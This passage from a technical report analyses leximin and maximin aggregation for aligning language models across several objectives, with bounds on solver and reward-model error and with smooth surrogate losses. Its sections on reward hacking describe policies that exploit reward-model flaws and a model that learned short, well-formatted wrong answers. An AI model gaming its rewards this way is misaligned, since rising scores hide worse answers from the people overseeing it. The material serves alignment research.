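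The solution (9, 9, 90) meets the element-wise definition because each value is only 10% below the exact solution's, but it fails the rival-based definition because the second value could be raised to 50 without reducing the lowest any further. The last solution fails all three tests because its lowest value, 8, is too far below 10, however large its other values are.

Every solution that passes the element-wise or the rival-based test also passes the scaled test. The earlier theorem, which reduces leximin to weighted sums and keeps the solver's factor α unchanged, uses this weaker scaled definition.

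For the two lowest positions, the rival-based definition guarantees closeness to the exact solution. No solution has a higher lowest value than x*, so x* is always a valid rival at the second position. If x passes the test, σ_2(x) must be at least α · σ_2(x*) − ε. At the third position, x* may no longer be a valid rival, because x may have a higher second value than x*. Abernethy and colleagues use the same argument for another way of computing leximin. The unstable examples need at least three objectives, so with only two, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, a sufficiently accurate solver gives a result close to exact leximin.

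With three or more objectives, a large distortion can be harmless or serious. In the example with h_1 and h_2, a tiny loss for group 1 allows a large improvement for group 2, and group 3 loses no more than group 2 gains. On the curved set, the second objective gains less than 0.01 and the third loses about 0.99. Both results pass the rival-based test at a very small tolerance, so the test doesn't distinguish them. Developers can look for such cases by slightly lowering the requirement from the first level and repeating the later steps. If the third objective then changes by much more than the requirement did, they should compare the two policies directly before choosing one.

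## What changes when the error is in the learned reward model?

A training run can fail because it optimises its objectives poorly or because the objectives themselves are wrong. Suppose a group's true satisfaction with a policy is 5, but the group's reward model gives the policy a 6. Longer training doesn't correct that mistake and can make things worse, because the run maximises the learned score.

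Developers can estimate how far a run's reward falls below the achievable maximum without knowing whether the reward model is right. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the highest average reward any policy can reach at a given KL divergence, using only scored answers from the reference model. Fewer than 1,000 answers per prompt were usually enough. In the paper's tests on safety and summarisation, the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO stayed well below the limit, while drawing many answers and keeping the one with the highest score came close to it. To find errors in the reward model, developers need evidence from outside it, such as fresh human judgements.

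Suppose the learned average f̂_i(x) of policy x on objective i differs from the true average f_i(x) by at most δ for every policy and objective.

### A small loss for maximin, a large one for leximin

We derive the following bounds here; they don't come from a published paper. Let x* be the true maximin policy, and let x̂ be the policy that maximises the lowest learned value.

1. The lowest true value of x̂ is at least its lowest learned value minus δ.
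2. The lowest learned value of x̂ is at least that of x*, because x̂ maximises it.
3. The lowest learned value of x* is at least its lowest true value minus δ.

Together, these steps give

min_i f_i(x̂) ≥ min_i f_i(x*) − 2δ.

If the run also ends ε below the best learned minimum, the loss is at most 2δ + ε, regardless of the number of objectives. The loss can reach the full 2δ. For example, with δ = 0.1, two policies with true minimums of 5 and 4.8 can both have a learned minimum of 4.9, and the run may return the worse one.

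Leximin has no such guarantee. Suppose two options have true values a = (1, 1) and b = (1, 10), so that leximin selects b. If the learned rewards are exact except that they underrate b by δ > 0 on the first objective, b appears to score (1 − δ, 10), and exact leximin selects a because its lowest value appears higher. Randomizing between the two doesn't help, because choosing b with probability p appears to lower the first objective to 1 − pδ, so leximin still gives b zero probability. The second objective therefore ends up at 1 instead of 10, however small δ is.

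An inexact solver can't cause this failure. If it finds a lowest value of 0.99 when 1 is possible, the second step requires only 0.99, and b still qualifies. In general, a solver's shortfall at the first level makes the next requirement too low, so the exact solution still meets it, whereas a reward error can make the requirement too high for the exact solution. Hartman and colleagues' guarantee for inexact solvers therefore doesn't apply to inexact rewards. Option a fails their test for any additive tolerance below 9, since b has the same lowest value and a second value 9 higher.

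With two objectives, developers can fix the problem by loosening the first requirement. They find the best learned minimum and subtract a slack of 2δ to get a threshold. Among the policies whose smallest learned value is at least that threshold, they then maximise the second-smallest learned value. Let x* now be the true leximin solution.

- The slack always keeps x* available. The best learned minimum is at most δ above the best true minimum, and the learned minimum of x* is at most δ below it.
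- The lowest true value falls by at most 4δ. The best learned minimum may be δ too low, the slack takes off another 2δ, and the chosen policy's own score may be δ too high.
- The second-smallest true value falls by at most 2δ, by the same three steps as for maximin, because x* is one of the policies under comparison.

With δ = 0.1, the requirement in the example is 0.8. Option b seems to score 0.9 on its first objective, so it qualifies and wins at the second level. (If developers maximise the sum of both values at the second level, which is easier when mixing is allowed, the loss is at most 4δ on each value.)

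With three objectives, the slack can harm the third. Suppose the options are a = (1, 2, 10) and b = (0.9, 3, 3), and the learned rewards are exactly right. Leximin selects a. Developers who know only that δ is at most 0.1 allow a slack of 0.2, which keeps b eligible. The rule then selects b for its higher second value, and the third value falls from 10 to 3. Even with the same slack at the second level, a is excluded because its second value is 2 and the requirement is 2.8. If mixing is also allowed, the rule selects b with probability 80% and a otherwise, so the expected third value is 4.4. The classifiers h_1 and h_2 showed the same instability earlier, and it can happen for any positive δ if b's first value is 1 − δ.

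Leximin without slack can reject the right policy because of a tiny reward error. Adding slack can make leximin reject the right policy even when the rewards have no error. If the two versions give very different policies, the reward models aren't accurate enough to determine which one leximin ranks higher.

### Percentages need a true zero

The bounds above are in reward points. A guarantee such as 90% of the best possible value means little for a learned reward, because the zero of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary. For example, if the best possible minimum is 5, a policy with a minimum of 4.5 reaches 90% of it. If we subtract 10 from every score, the same two minimums become −5 and −5.5. The 90% guarantee would then require a minimum of at least −4.5, which no policy can reach.

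The gap between the two minimums is 0.5 points both times, so an additive guarantee still holds after any common shift. A gap in points also corresponds to a preference rate. If one answer scores 0.2 points more than another, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people prefer it about 55% of the time. If a loss of 2δ with δ = 0.1 is spread evenly over all prompts, the model therefore predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring answer only slightly more often than half the time.

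Additive bounds still need a common zero across objectives, because δ includes any error in the zero. If the zero of the harmlessness reward is 3 points too low, δ is at least 3, even if the model ranks every pair of answers correctly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that a reward model can fit the Bradley-Terry comparisons perfectly and still be any distance from the true reward. Part of that distance can be a shift in the zero, which matters for maximin, as explained earlier, but not in their single-reward setting.

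### What the statistical theorems guarantee

One source of error is that developers measure each group's results on a sample. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* proves a generalisation theorem for this case. Here the values are error rates, so lower is better, and δ is the largest gap between a group's error on the sample and its error in the population, over all models and groups. If a model is approximately lexifair on the sample for the first k levels with tolerance τ, then it is approximately lexifair in the population with tolerance

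τ + 2kδ.

The theorem uses the convex definition, which compares sums of the highest errors. A sum of k errors can be off by kδ for the model itself and by another kδ for the best model in the comparison. With τ = 0.02, δ = 0.01 and three levels, the tolerance rises to 0.02 + 2 × 3 × 0.01 = 0.08.

For classifiers, the paper also works out how much data from the smallest group is enough to keep the tolerance from more than doubling. This amount is proportional to k²/τ², multiplied by a factor that depends mainly on how complex the classifiers are, so the amount for ten levels is about 100 times the amount for one.

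This theorem is consistent with the example of a and b, which can be restated in error rates. Suppose two classifiers have true errors of (50%, 50%) and (50%, 10%) on groups 1 and 2, but the second classifier's error on group 1 is 51% in the sample. Lexifairness on the sample then selects the first classifier, which leaves group 2 with an error of 50% instead of 10%. Under the theorem, this classifier is still approximately lexifair in the population, with a tolerance of 4 percentage points.

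The explanation is that the formal definition of slack limits its size but lets it differ from model to model and be negative. A slack of −1 point at the first level excludes the second classifier, and proportionally smaller negative slacks exclude its mixtures with the first. Only the first classifier then remains at the second level. The proof relies on this freedom to ensure that the same models remain at each level in the population and in the sample. So the theorem is correct, but it doesn't rule out a loss of 40 points for one group. It also covers only sampling error and assumes the labels are correct.

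Zhong and colleagues use the comparisons to estimate a reward for each group, along with a set of other rewards that the data don't rule out. They then score every policy by the least favourable rewards in these sets and choose the policy with the highest score. Suppose a familiar policy has an estimated minimum across groups of 5 with a margin of 0.5, and an unusual one has an estimated minimum of 7 with a margin of 4. Ordinary maximin selects the unusual policy, but the pessimistic version selects the familiar one, because subtracting the margins leaves 4.5 for the familiar policy and 3 for the unusual one.

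Pessimism changes which errors matter. If the true rewards lie within the sets, the chosen policy is at least as good as its pessimistic score, which is at least as high as the pessimistic score of the best policy. The loss is therefore no larger than the uncertainty about the best policy, however uncertain the others are. For maximin over n groups with N comparisons each, Zhong and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − p, the loss is at most a constant times

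C* · √[(r² + d·r²·log d / n + log(n/p)) / N].

Here d is the number of features that describe an answer, and r is the number of directions in feature space that the groups' rewards share. If the groups supply different numbers of comparisons, N is the smallest of them. Sharing information between groups helps only when the number of groups is much larger than r². For three groups and a large d, the formula gives no advantage over learning each reward separately.

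The factor C* measures how well the comparisons cover the features of the best policy's answers. It is large if that policy depends on a feature that hardly varied between the answers people compared. For example, if the best policy writes long answers but the compared answers were almost equally long, the comparisons provide little information about how people value length. When such a feature varies a tenth as much, its contribution to C* is ten times as large, and offsetting that increase takes 100 times as many comparisons.

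The theorem assumes that each group's reward is a linear function of known features, that comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that developers know which group every comparison comes from. The groups' preferences must be varied enough to reveal all r shared directions, and annotators must answer honestly. The same constant sets the zero point of every group's reward. The theorem also considers only deterministic policies, although a mixture of policies can have a higher minimum across groups than any single deterministic policy.

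Zhong and colleagues prove bounds of the same form for the average and for Nash welfare, but their theorems don't cover leximin. The argument above works because the best policy always stays in the comparison, whereas leximin may exclude that policy before reaching its second level. If the data contain less information about b = (1, 10) than about a = (1, 1) on the first objective, b has the lower pessimistic minimum, and exact leximin excludes it.

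Their simulation has three prompts, nine possible answers and 24 groups, half of which supply twice as many comparisons as the others. Policies trained for pessimistic Nash welfare had a better minimum than policies trained on one reward fitted to everyone's comparisons. This supports keeping the groups' data separate, but it doesn't test pessimistic maximin, because every policy from their method was trained for Nash welfare. They describe algorithms of this type as computationally heavy and leave applying them to large language models to future work.

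### Small groups and noisy minimums

A single δ for all objectives must be as large as the error for the least well-measured group. Suppose developers score one fixed policy on a random sample of prompts from each group, with scores between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives a 95% margin of error of 0.014 for a group with 10,000 prompts and 0.14 for a group with 100. The bound on maximin's loss then depends on the larger margin, even if every other group has plenty of data.

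Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, find the same dependence for a different notion of fairness. They train reward models under constraints that keep predictions similar across demographic groups. More computation reduces two of the three parts of their bound on the remaining gap between groups, but the third falls only with the square root of the number of examples from the smallest group.

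Maximin can also give a faulty reward model more influence than a plain sum does. In a sum over ten groups, each reward model has a tenth of the weight. Maximin can put all the weight on one group, and if that group's scores are low because its reward model is faulty, the whole training run optimizes for the faulty scores.

Even when errors average out to zero, the minimum of several noisy scores is lower on average than the true minimum. Suppose all groups have the same true average, and each group's measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s. The measured minimum is then too low by 0.56s on average with two groups, 0.85s with three and 1.54s with ten.

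This bias can change which policy looks best because it is largest for policies that treat groups equally. With ten groups and s = 0.3, a policy that gives every group a true score of 5 has an average measured minimum of about 4.54, because any of the ten scores may come out lowest. Another policy gives one group 4.7 and the other nine 8. Its measured minimum is about 4.7 on average, since the same group is almost always lowest. A developer who compares the measured minimums will choose the second policy more often than not, although its true minimum is lower.

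One remedy is to identify the lowest group on one set of prompts and measure its average again on a second set. The new measurement has no downward bias for that group. But the group may not be the true lowest, so this estimate of the minimum tends to be too high. Developers can report both figures, or measure the groups near the bottom on more prompts until the difference no longer matters.

### Policies that exploit reward errors

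The bound δ has to hold for every policy that training could reach, but developers usually check a reward model only on answers from the reference model. Suppose 1% of those answers contain a flaw, and the reward model scores them at 1 when their true value is −1. It scores all other answers correctly at 0. The average error on the reference model's answers is then only 0.02. The table shows the results of exact training with a KL penalty of strength β.

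| Policy | Flawed answers | Learned average | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| β = 1 | 2.7% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| β = 0.2 | 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| β = 0.1 | 99.6% | 1.00 | −1.00 |

At β = 0.1, the average error is almost 2, about 100 times the estimate from the check. Researchers call this reward hacking. Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for the true reward lost to it. The formula contains the reward error as exp(error/β), so the effect of an error grows exponentially as the penalty gets weaker. They also prove that, for a fixed β and bounded rewards, the loss is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers. The constant depends on β, so a check on reference answers is more informative for lightly trained policies than for heavily trained ones.

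Once answers that exploit an error raise the lowest group's learned average above another group's, maximin moves the weight to other groups, even though the first group may be worse off than before. A plain sum would also reward these answers, but its weights would stay fixed. Developers who use maximin therefore need a check of each group's satisfaction that doesn't rely on the learned reward model, including for the groups whose learned scores have risen most.

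### Several models of the same reward

A common defence against reward model error is to train an ensemble of reward models for the same objective and combine their scores. Taking the lowest score is a form of pessimism. It is easy to confuse with maximin, which compares different quantities, such as the satisfaction of different groups, rather than several estimates of one quantity.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which ensembles reduced reward hacking and some ways of combining the models worked better than others. Their own theorem concerns the mean of the reward models, not the minimum. If the models are bounded, trained independently and equal to the true reward on average, the true reward of a policy trained on their mean approaches that of ideal training as models are added. The bound on the difference is inversely proportional to the square root of the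 number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models.

It is a strong assumption that the reward models are right on average. If annotators tend to overrate confident answers, every model learns the same preference, and neither averaging the models' scores nor taking the minimum removes it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave such shared errors to future work.

When the errors differ between models, the minimum is more cautious than the mean, as the following example with three models shows.

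| Answer | Scores from three models | Mean | Minimum | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two models overrate it | 1, 1, −1 | 0.33 | −1 | −1 |
| One model underrates it | 1, 1, −1 | 0.33 | −1 | 1 |

The mean ranks both unusual answers above the ordinary one, and the minimum ranks both below it. Neither rule can separate the two unusual answers, because their scores are identical. The minimum therefore suits objectives for which accepting a bad answer is worse than missing a good one. That assumption is reasonable for safety but harder to defend for helpfulness.

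Taking the minimum over an ensemble of reward models can also distort maximin across objectives. Suppose two groups are equally satisfied, but the reward models disagree more about the first group, with a standard deviation of 0.5 compared with 0.1 for the second. With three models and normally distributed errors, the ensemble minimum lowers the first group's estimated reward by about 0.42 on average and the second's by about 0.08. Maximin then favours the first group because its reward is harder to learn, not because that group is worse off, though a developer may want this as insurance.

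The result also depends on where developers take the ensemble minimum. Zhong and colleagues choose one least favourable reward for each group and apply it to the whole policy. Taking the lowest score separately for each answer is more pessimistic, because a different model can supply it each time.

### Bad results from valid rewards

Answers can get worse while the reward rises, even when the reward model isn't faulty. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe a case in which each reward measures what it should. They trained models on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards for giving a correct answer, using the required format and staying within a length limit. Between steps 35 and 40, the sum of the rewards rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to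 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose by about 0.70, which more than offset the fall in accuracy.

The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn 2 of the 3 points. A correct answer in the right format and within the length limit earns all 3, so the model could maximize the weighted sum without giving up correctness. But format and length are easier to learn than correctness. Once most sampled answers are short and wrong, the algorithm has few correct ones to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues call this aggregation-induced reward hacking.

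Their remedy, AMRP, gives more weight to rewards that lag behind the others, fluctuate or have stopped improving. They compared it with fixed equal weights and with an existing method that only gives more weight to low-scoring rewards. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
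|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| More weight on low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Training with fixed weights made the model less accurate. The plain sum still ranks that model above the one trained with AMRP, but maximin ranks the AMRP model first because its lowest score, 60.7, is higher. The failure is therefore partly a training problem, since the run never reached the best answers, and partly a result of weighting format and length as heavily as accuracy.

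The method that favours low scores is the closest of these to maximin. It raised accuracy by 6 points over fixed weights in the table, but when Yuan and colleagues repeated the comparison with GDPO, its accuracy was 43.0%, compared with 52.5% for fixed weights and 57.2% for AMRP. Giving the lowest reward extra weight doesn't guarantee that training can improve it.

The study involves neither faulty rewards nor a true maximin rule, so it provides no direct evidence about δ. Yuan and colleagues note that AMRP doesn't check whether the rewards are right, and that biases in reward models can still reach the trained policy. Developers can tell the two problems apart by recording each reward separately during training. In the mathematics example, the accuracy reward itself fell, whereas with a faulty reward model, all the learned scores can rise while the answers get worse.

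### Raters who misreport

Errors in comparisons may also be deliberate. Zhong and colleagues report that Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues showed in 2025 that methods for combining several groups' feedback, including pessimistic ones, need not be strategyproof. This means a group can sometimes get a better result by misreporting its preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues also analyse the trade-off between encouraging honest answers and getting good results for all groups together.

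Maximin can favor a group whose learned preference is weaker than its true one. Suppose group 1 prefers formal answers by 2 points and group 2 prefers casual ones by 2 points, with each group's less preferred answer scored at zero. Maximin gives formal answers half the time, so both groups average 1 point. If group 1 answers about 39% of its comparisons at random, it chooses the formal answer 73% of the time instead of 88%, and its learned preference shrinks to 1 point. Maximin then raises the share of formal answers to two thirds to equalize the groups' learned averages. Group 1's true average rises to 1.33, and group 2's falls to 0.67.

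Under the plain sum, the same trick would backfire, because group 2's 2 points would outweigh group 1's 1 point and every answer would be casual. The incentive under maximin also depends on which answer scores zero. If each group's favourite answer scores zero, a policy's score measures how much the group loses, and a group gains by exaggerating its preferences instead.

A uniform δ offers little protection because a group can make the error in its own reward as large as its answers allow. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help either if the same people keep misreporting. Developers can look for unusually inconsistent answers, but honest annotators who are careless or nearly indifferent produce the same pattern.

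## Can one smooth objective stand in for leximin?

Computing leximin level by level takes several training runs, each with constraints that depend on the previous run. It would be simpler to combine a policy's objective values into one number and train once to raise it. No formula reproduces the leximin ranking exactly for all possible values, but several come close, and researchers have trained language models with related formulas.

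### Why no formula matches leximin exactly

No function can give every pair of objective values a real number so that the pair leximin ranks higher always gets the larger number. Suppose there were such a function u. For any real number s, leximin ranks (s, s + 2) above (s, s + 1), so there is a gap between the numbers u gives them. Gaps for different values of s can't overlap, because leximin ranks both pairs for a larger s above both pairs for a smaller s. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every real number would need its own fraction. That is impossible, because one can list all the fractions one by one but not all the real numbers. The same argument works for more than two objectives.

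With finitely many options, the problem disappears. Developers can sort the options by leximin and number them, although by then they already know the best one. A formula is more useful when the values have a known smallest gap g, so that any two different values differ by at least g. Developers can then minimise

L_c(x) = exp(−c f_1(x)) + … + exp(−c f_n(x)),

which reproduces the leximin ranking exactly if c is at least (log n)/g. To see why, take the first position at which two sorted vectors differ. From there on, each of the better vector's terms is at most 1/n of the worse vector's term at that position. Even together, they add up to less than the worse vector's remaining terms.

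For three objectives with whole-number scores, c = 1.1 is enough. If each objective is the share of 500 test prompts that a model passes, the scores come in steps of 0.002 and c has to be about 550. When policies can be mixed, there is no smallest gap between their true average scores, because a small enough change in the mixture can make the difference arbitrarily small.

### The exponential loss

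L_c is called the exponential loss. To express it in reward points, divide it by n, take the logarithm and multiply by −1/c:

m_c(x) = −(1/c) · log[L_c(x)/n].

Maximising this soft minimum is the same as minimising L_c. The soft minimum lies between the lowest value and the lowest value plus (log n)/c. As c approaches zero, it approaches the plain average.

If objective i rises slightly, the soft minimum rises at the rate

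w_i = exp(−c f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(−c f_j(x)).

Each training step can therefore use an ordinary weighted sum, with weights that developers update as the averages change. Byeon and colleagues' ERAM algorithm has the same weights at convergence, with c equal to 1/τ_w. For a policy with values (3, 5, 5), the weights at c = 1 are about 79%, 11% and 11%. At c = 10, the second and third objectives each have a weight of about two billionths, so they would have almost no effect on training.

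With the exponential loss, subtracting the same KL penalty from every objective lowers the soft minimum by exactly that penalty. In the earlier example, training changed the penalised values from (2, 5) to (1.9, 7.9), and leximin rejected the change. The soft minimum also rejects it at c = 1 but accepts it at c = 0.5.

### How close the minimiser gets

Abernethy and colleagues prove that the exact minimiser's lowest value is at most (log n)/c below the leximin solution's lowest value, and that its second-lowest value is at most (log(n − 1))/c below the leximin solution's second-lowest. With three objectives and c = 10, these limits are (log 3)/10 ≈ 0.11 and (log 2)/10 ≈ 0.07. They hold for any set of options that has a leximin solution and a minimiser, whether or not the set is convex.

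The proof compares the losses of the leximin solution x* and the minimiser x_c. The largest term in the loss of x_c is exp(−c σ_1(x_c)), and the whole loss is no larger than that of x*, which is at most n · exp(−c σ_1(x*)). Taking logarithms gives the first limit. The proof of the second limit removes the largest term from both losses. The term removed from x_c is at least as large as the one removed from x*, because x* has the highest possible lowest value, so the remaining loss of x_c is no larger than that of x*. The argument does not extend to the third position because x_c may have a higher second value than x*.

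The third value can fall far below its leximin level. In Abernethy and colleagues' example, the options are all the mixtures of (s, s, 1) and (0, 2/3, 2/3), where s is tiny. Leximin selects the first, because its lowest value is s rather than 0. With s = 0.000001, the exponential loss selects the second for every c up to about 19, which leaves the third value at 0.67 instead of 1. Even at c = 100, the third value is only 0.93. For any c, a small enough s leaves the third value a third below its leximin level.

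This may be acceptable. Minimising the loss takes a millionth of a point from the lowest objective and adds two thirds of a point to the second, a trade that someone who shares Harsanyi's doubts about leximin would approve of. Abernethy and colleagues show that the level-by-level algorithm could return the minimiser with an additive tolerance of (log n)/c at every step, so the minimiser also passes Hartman and colleagues' rival-based test with that tolerance.

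As c grows, the minimiser converges to the leximin solution if the set is lexicographically stable, but otherwise it may not. Abernethy and colleagues give an example with eight objectives, in which the leximin solution has seven zeros and a 1. The set also contains options that lower one of the zero objectives by 1/c, raise the other six by half as much, and reduce the last objective from 1 to 1/2. For every c of 2 or more, such an option has a lower exponential loss than the leximin solution. As c grows, the changes to the first seven objectives shrink, but the last objective stays at 1/2.

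The convergence theorem allows inexact minimisation only if the loss is within exp(−cM) of its minimum, where M is the largest absolute value that any objective takes. If M is 1, this margin is 0.00005 at c = 10 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ at c = 100. The lowest value is much less sensitive to inexact minimisation, because a run that ends h below the best soft minimum lowers the guarantee on that value by only h. An ordinary run with a large c is therefore a reasonable way to approximate maximin, but it does little to control the second-lowest and higher values.

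### Multiplicative weights with shrinking steps

The multiplicative-weights procedure described earlier for maximin can also minimise this loss. Umar Syed showed in 2010 that the procedure can miss the leximin solution when its step size is constant. With a constant step, the weights depend on each objective's total over all rounds. These totals keep growing, which has the same effect as raising c in every round.

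Abernethy and colleagues use a step size of c/t in round t instead. The weight of objective i is then proportional to exp(−c × its average so far), so the sharpness c stays fixed. The procedure becomes Frank-Wolfe, a standard optimisation method in which each round finds the best policy for the current weights and moves the mixture a fraction 1/t of the way towards it. After T rounds, the mixture's soft minimum is below the best possible by at most a constant times c · (log T)/T. Making c ten times larger therefore takes somewhat more than ten times as many rounds for the same guarantee. Each round is still an ordinary run on a weighted sum, and the result is still a mixture.

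### Power means and rank weights

The power mean, also called a p-norm rule, is

[(f_1(x)^p + … + f_n(x)^p)/n]^(1/p).

The power mean with exponent p requires positive values. It is the average at p = 1, and it approaches the geometric mean (which ranks options as Nash welfare does) as p approaches zero and the minimum as p approaches minus infinity. For negative p, it ranks options as the exponential loss does when applied to the logarithms of the values, with c = −p. The bound on how far the lowest value can fall below the best achievable minimum is therefore a ratio rather than a difference. With three objectives and p = −10, maximizing the power mean gives a lowest value of at least 3^(−1/10), or about 90%, of that best minimum.

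Adding the same constant to all objectives can change which option a power mean selects, but not which option the exponential loss selects. The power mean's choice is unaffected when all objectives are multiplied by the same number, which for the exponential loss is equivalent to changing c. Shifting objectives by different amounts can change the choice under either rule. If all harmlessness scores fall by 3 points, as in the earlier example, the exponential loss at c = 1 multiplies harmlessness's weight relative to the other objectives by 20.

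An ordered weighted average attaches its weights to ranks instead of named objectives:

v_1 σ_1(x) + v_2 σ_2(x) + … + v_n σ_n(x), with v_1 ≥ v_2 ≥ … ≥ v_n ≥ 0.

Economists call this a generalised Gini rule. Equal weights give the plain sum, and putting all the weight on v_1 gives maximin. The table applies the three families to the earlier options, with the rank weights rescaled to add up to 1.

| Rule | (3, 5, 5) | (3, 3, 9) | (2, 9, 9) |
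|---|---|---|---|
| Soft minimum, c = 0.1 | 4.29 | 4.63 | 6.09 |
| Soft minimum, c = 1 | 3.86 | 3.40 | 3.10 |
| Power mean, p = −1 | 4.09 | 3.86 | 4.15 |
| Power mean, p = −2 | 3.96 | 3.58 | 3.30 |
| Rank weights 4, 2, 1 | 3.86 | 3.86 | 5.00 |
| Rank weights 64, 8, 1 | 3.25 | 3.08 | 2.86 |

The sharper version of each rule ranks the three options as leximin does. Rank weights are guaranteed to match leximin if each weight is at least 1 + R/g times the next, where R is the range of the values and g is the smallest difference between two distinct values. Here R is 7 and g is 1, which gives the factor of 8 in the last row. For ten objectives scored from 0 to 10 in hundredths, the factor is 1,001, which makes the first weight about 10²⁷ times the last.

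For the mixtures of any finite list of policies, some finite set of rank weights gives exactly the leximin solution, and the weights 64, 8 and 1 do so here. The rule with these weights equals 56S_1 + 7S_2 + S_3, where S_t is the sum of the t smallest values, and it is concave because each of these sums is concave. This is an advantage over the exponential loss, which never quite reaches the leximin solution. At c = 10, the exponential loss gives (3, 3, 9) a probability of about 1.2%, for average values of (3, 4.98, 5.05). Developers who use rank weights still have to guess how steep to make them, and the rule isn't smooth, because the weights jump whenever two objectives swap ranks.

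### What sharpness costs when scores are noisy

Under the exponential loss, the ratio of two objectives' weights is

w_i / w_j = exp(c · [f_j(x) − f_i(x)]).

If each measured score can be wrong by up to δ, the difference in the exponent can be wrong by up to 2δ, so errors can multiply the ratio by up to exp(2cδ). The table shows the effect for three objectives and δ = 0.1.

| c | Most the lowest value can lose to smoothing | Most that errors can multiply a weight ratio by |
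|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 7.4 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 22,000 |

Suppose two groups both have a true average of 5, so their weights should be equal, but their learned averages are 4.9 and 5.1. At c = 1 the weights are 55% and 45%, at c = 10 they are 88% and 12%, and at c = 50 the first group has practically all the weight. Raising c imitates leximin more closely, but it also makes the weights more sensitive to errors in the learned rewards. Sampling noise has the same effect. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and developers estimate each average from 64 answers, the standard error is 0.125, so the weights would swing from batch to batch even with perfect reward models.

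A distorted weight ratio doesn't mean an equally large loss. The same three steps that gave maximin a loss of at most 2δ give the soft minimum a loss of at most

2δ + (log n)/c

on the lowest objective. With δ = 0.1 and three objectives, this is 0.31 at c = 10 and 0.22 at c = 50. Raising c fivefold thus improves the guarantee by less than 0.1, while the possible distortion of the weights grows from 7.4 to 22,000. The other objectives pay for this, because noise decides which of them the run neglects. There is little reason to make (log n)/c much smaller than 2δ.

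### Rewards that level off

The first language-model methods of this kind left the training algorithm alone and changed the reward for each answer. In their 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues subtract a reference score from each reward, as described earlier, and then replace the difference d_i with

−log(1 + exp(−d_i)).

This is the log-probability, under the Bradley-Terry model, that people prefer the answer to the reference. If people judge the qualities independently, adding the transformed rewards gives the log-probability that the answer beats the reference on every quality. Suppose one answer beats the references 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another beats them 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw rewards have the same sum. The transformation raises the balanced answer's probability relative to the other by a factor of 1.8 at β =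 1.

The curve is flat well above the reference, so further gains there hardly count. Well below the reference, it is almost a straight line with slope 1, so the method is close to a plain sum. For example, it ranks differences from the reference of (−5.8, −2) above (−4, −4), although the lowest value is 1.8 points lower. The method resembles maximin only when some rewards are above their references and others are below. It also scores each answer separately, so it can't be used to maximize the lowest average reward.

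Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small PaLM 2 model, with two reward models of 220 million parameters and Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted an answer as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the original model's median on both qualities. The transformed rewards did substantially better than the best of nine weighted sums at the same KL divergence. The transformed rewards also did better when the original model drew up to 191 answers and kept the one with the highest combined reward, which suggests that the gain doesn't come only from easier training. The test favours the method, because a win requires success on both qualities, which is what the transformed reward measures. In a separate test on helpfulness alone, neither subtracting the reference nor applying the curve helped without the other.

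Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow their curve from economics. The Inada conditions describe a person for whom the first piece of bread is immensely valuable and each further piece worth less. Their transformation has a threshold t, a slope b and a curvature ρ:

- above t, the reward r becomes [(r − t + 1)^(1−ρ) − 1]/(1 − ρ), or log(r − t + 1) if ρ = 1;
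- at or below t, it becomes b · (r − t).

The Inada conditions require the slope to rise without limit as the amount of the good approaches zero, but the line below the threshold has a constant slope. When all rewards are below their thresholds, the method is exactly a weighted sum. In the main experiment, Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness reward, with t = 0, b = 2 and ρ = 1. Below zero, a point of harmlessness was worth two points of helpfulness. A 3-point gain in helpfulness would therefore outweigh a 1-point fall in harmlessness even if harmlessness were already at −10, so the method is far from maximin there.

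They trained a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters for 20,000 steps and compared it with one trained on the plain sum of the two rewards. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model judged the answers. On harmlessness, the new model won about 34% of comparisons, lost about 11% and tied 55%. The paper reports this as a 75% win rate, which leaves out ties. On helpfulness, the new model won 52% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The table shows the results without each part of the curve. The preference scores count a tie as half a win.

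| Transformation | Harmlessness preference | Harmlessness ties | Helpfulness preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full (b = 2, ρ = 1) | 0.61 | 55% | 0.52 |
| No extra slope below t (b = 1, ρ = 1) | 0.57 | 82% | 0.27 |
| No levelling off above t (b = 2, ρ = 0) | 0.57 | 52% | 0.59 |

The version that only levels off became evasive and much less helpful. Compared with the full version, the one with only the steeper slope gained more in helpfulness than it lost in harmlessness. The steeper slope therefore seems to matter most, and it simply doubles the weight on harmlessness below the threshold. The comparison with the plain sum can't show whether a sum with more weight on harmlessness would have done as well.

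### Steering towards a target

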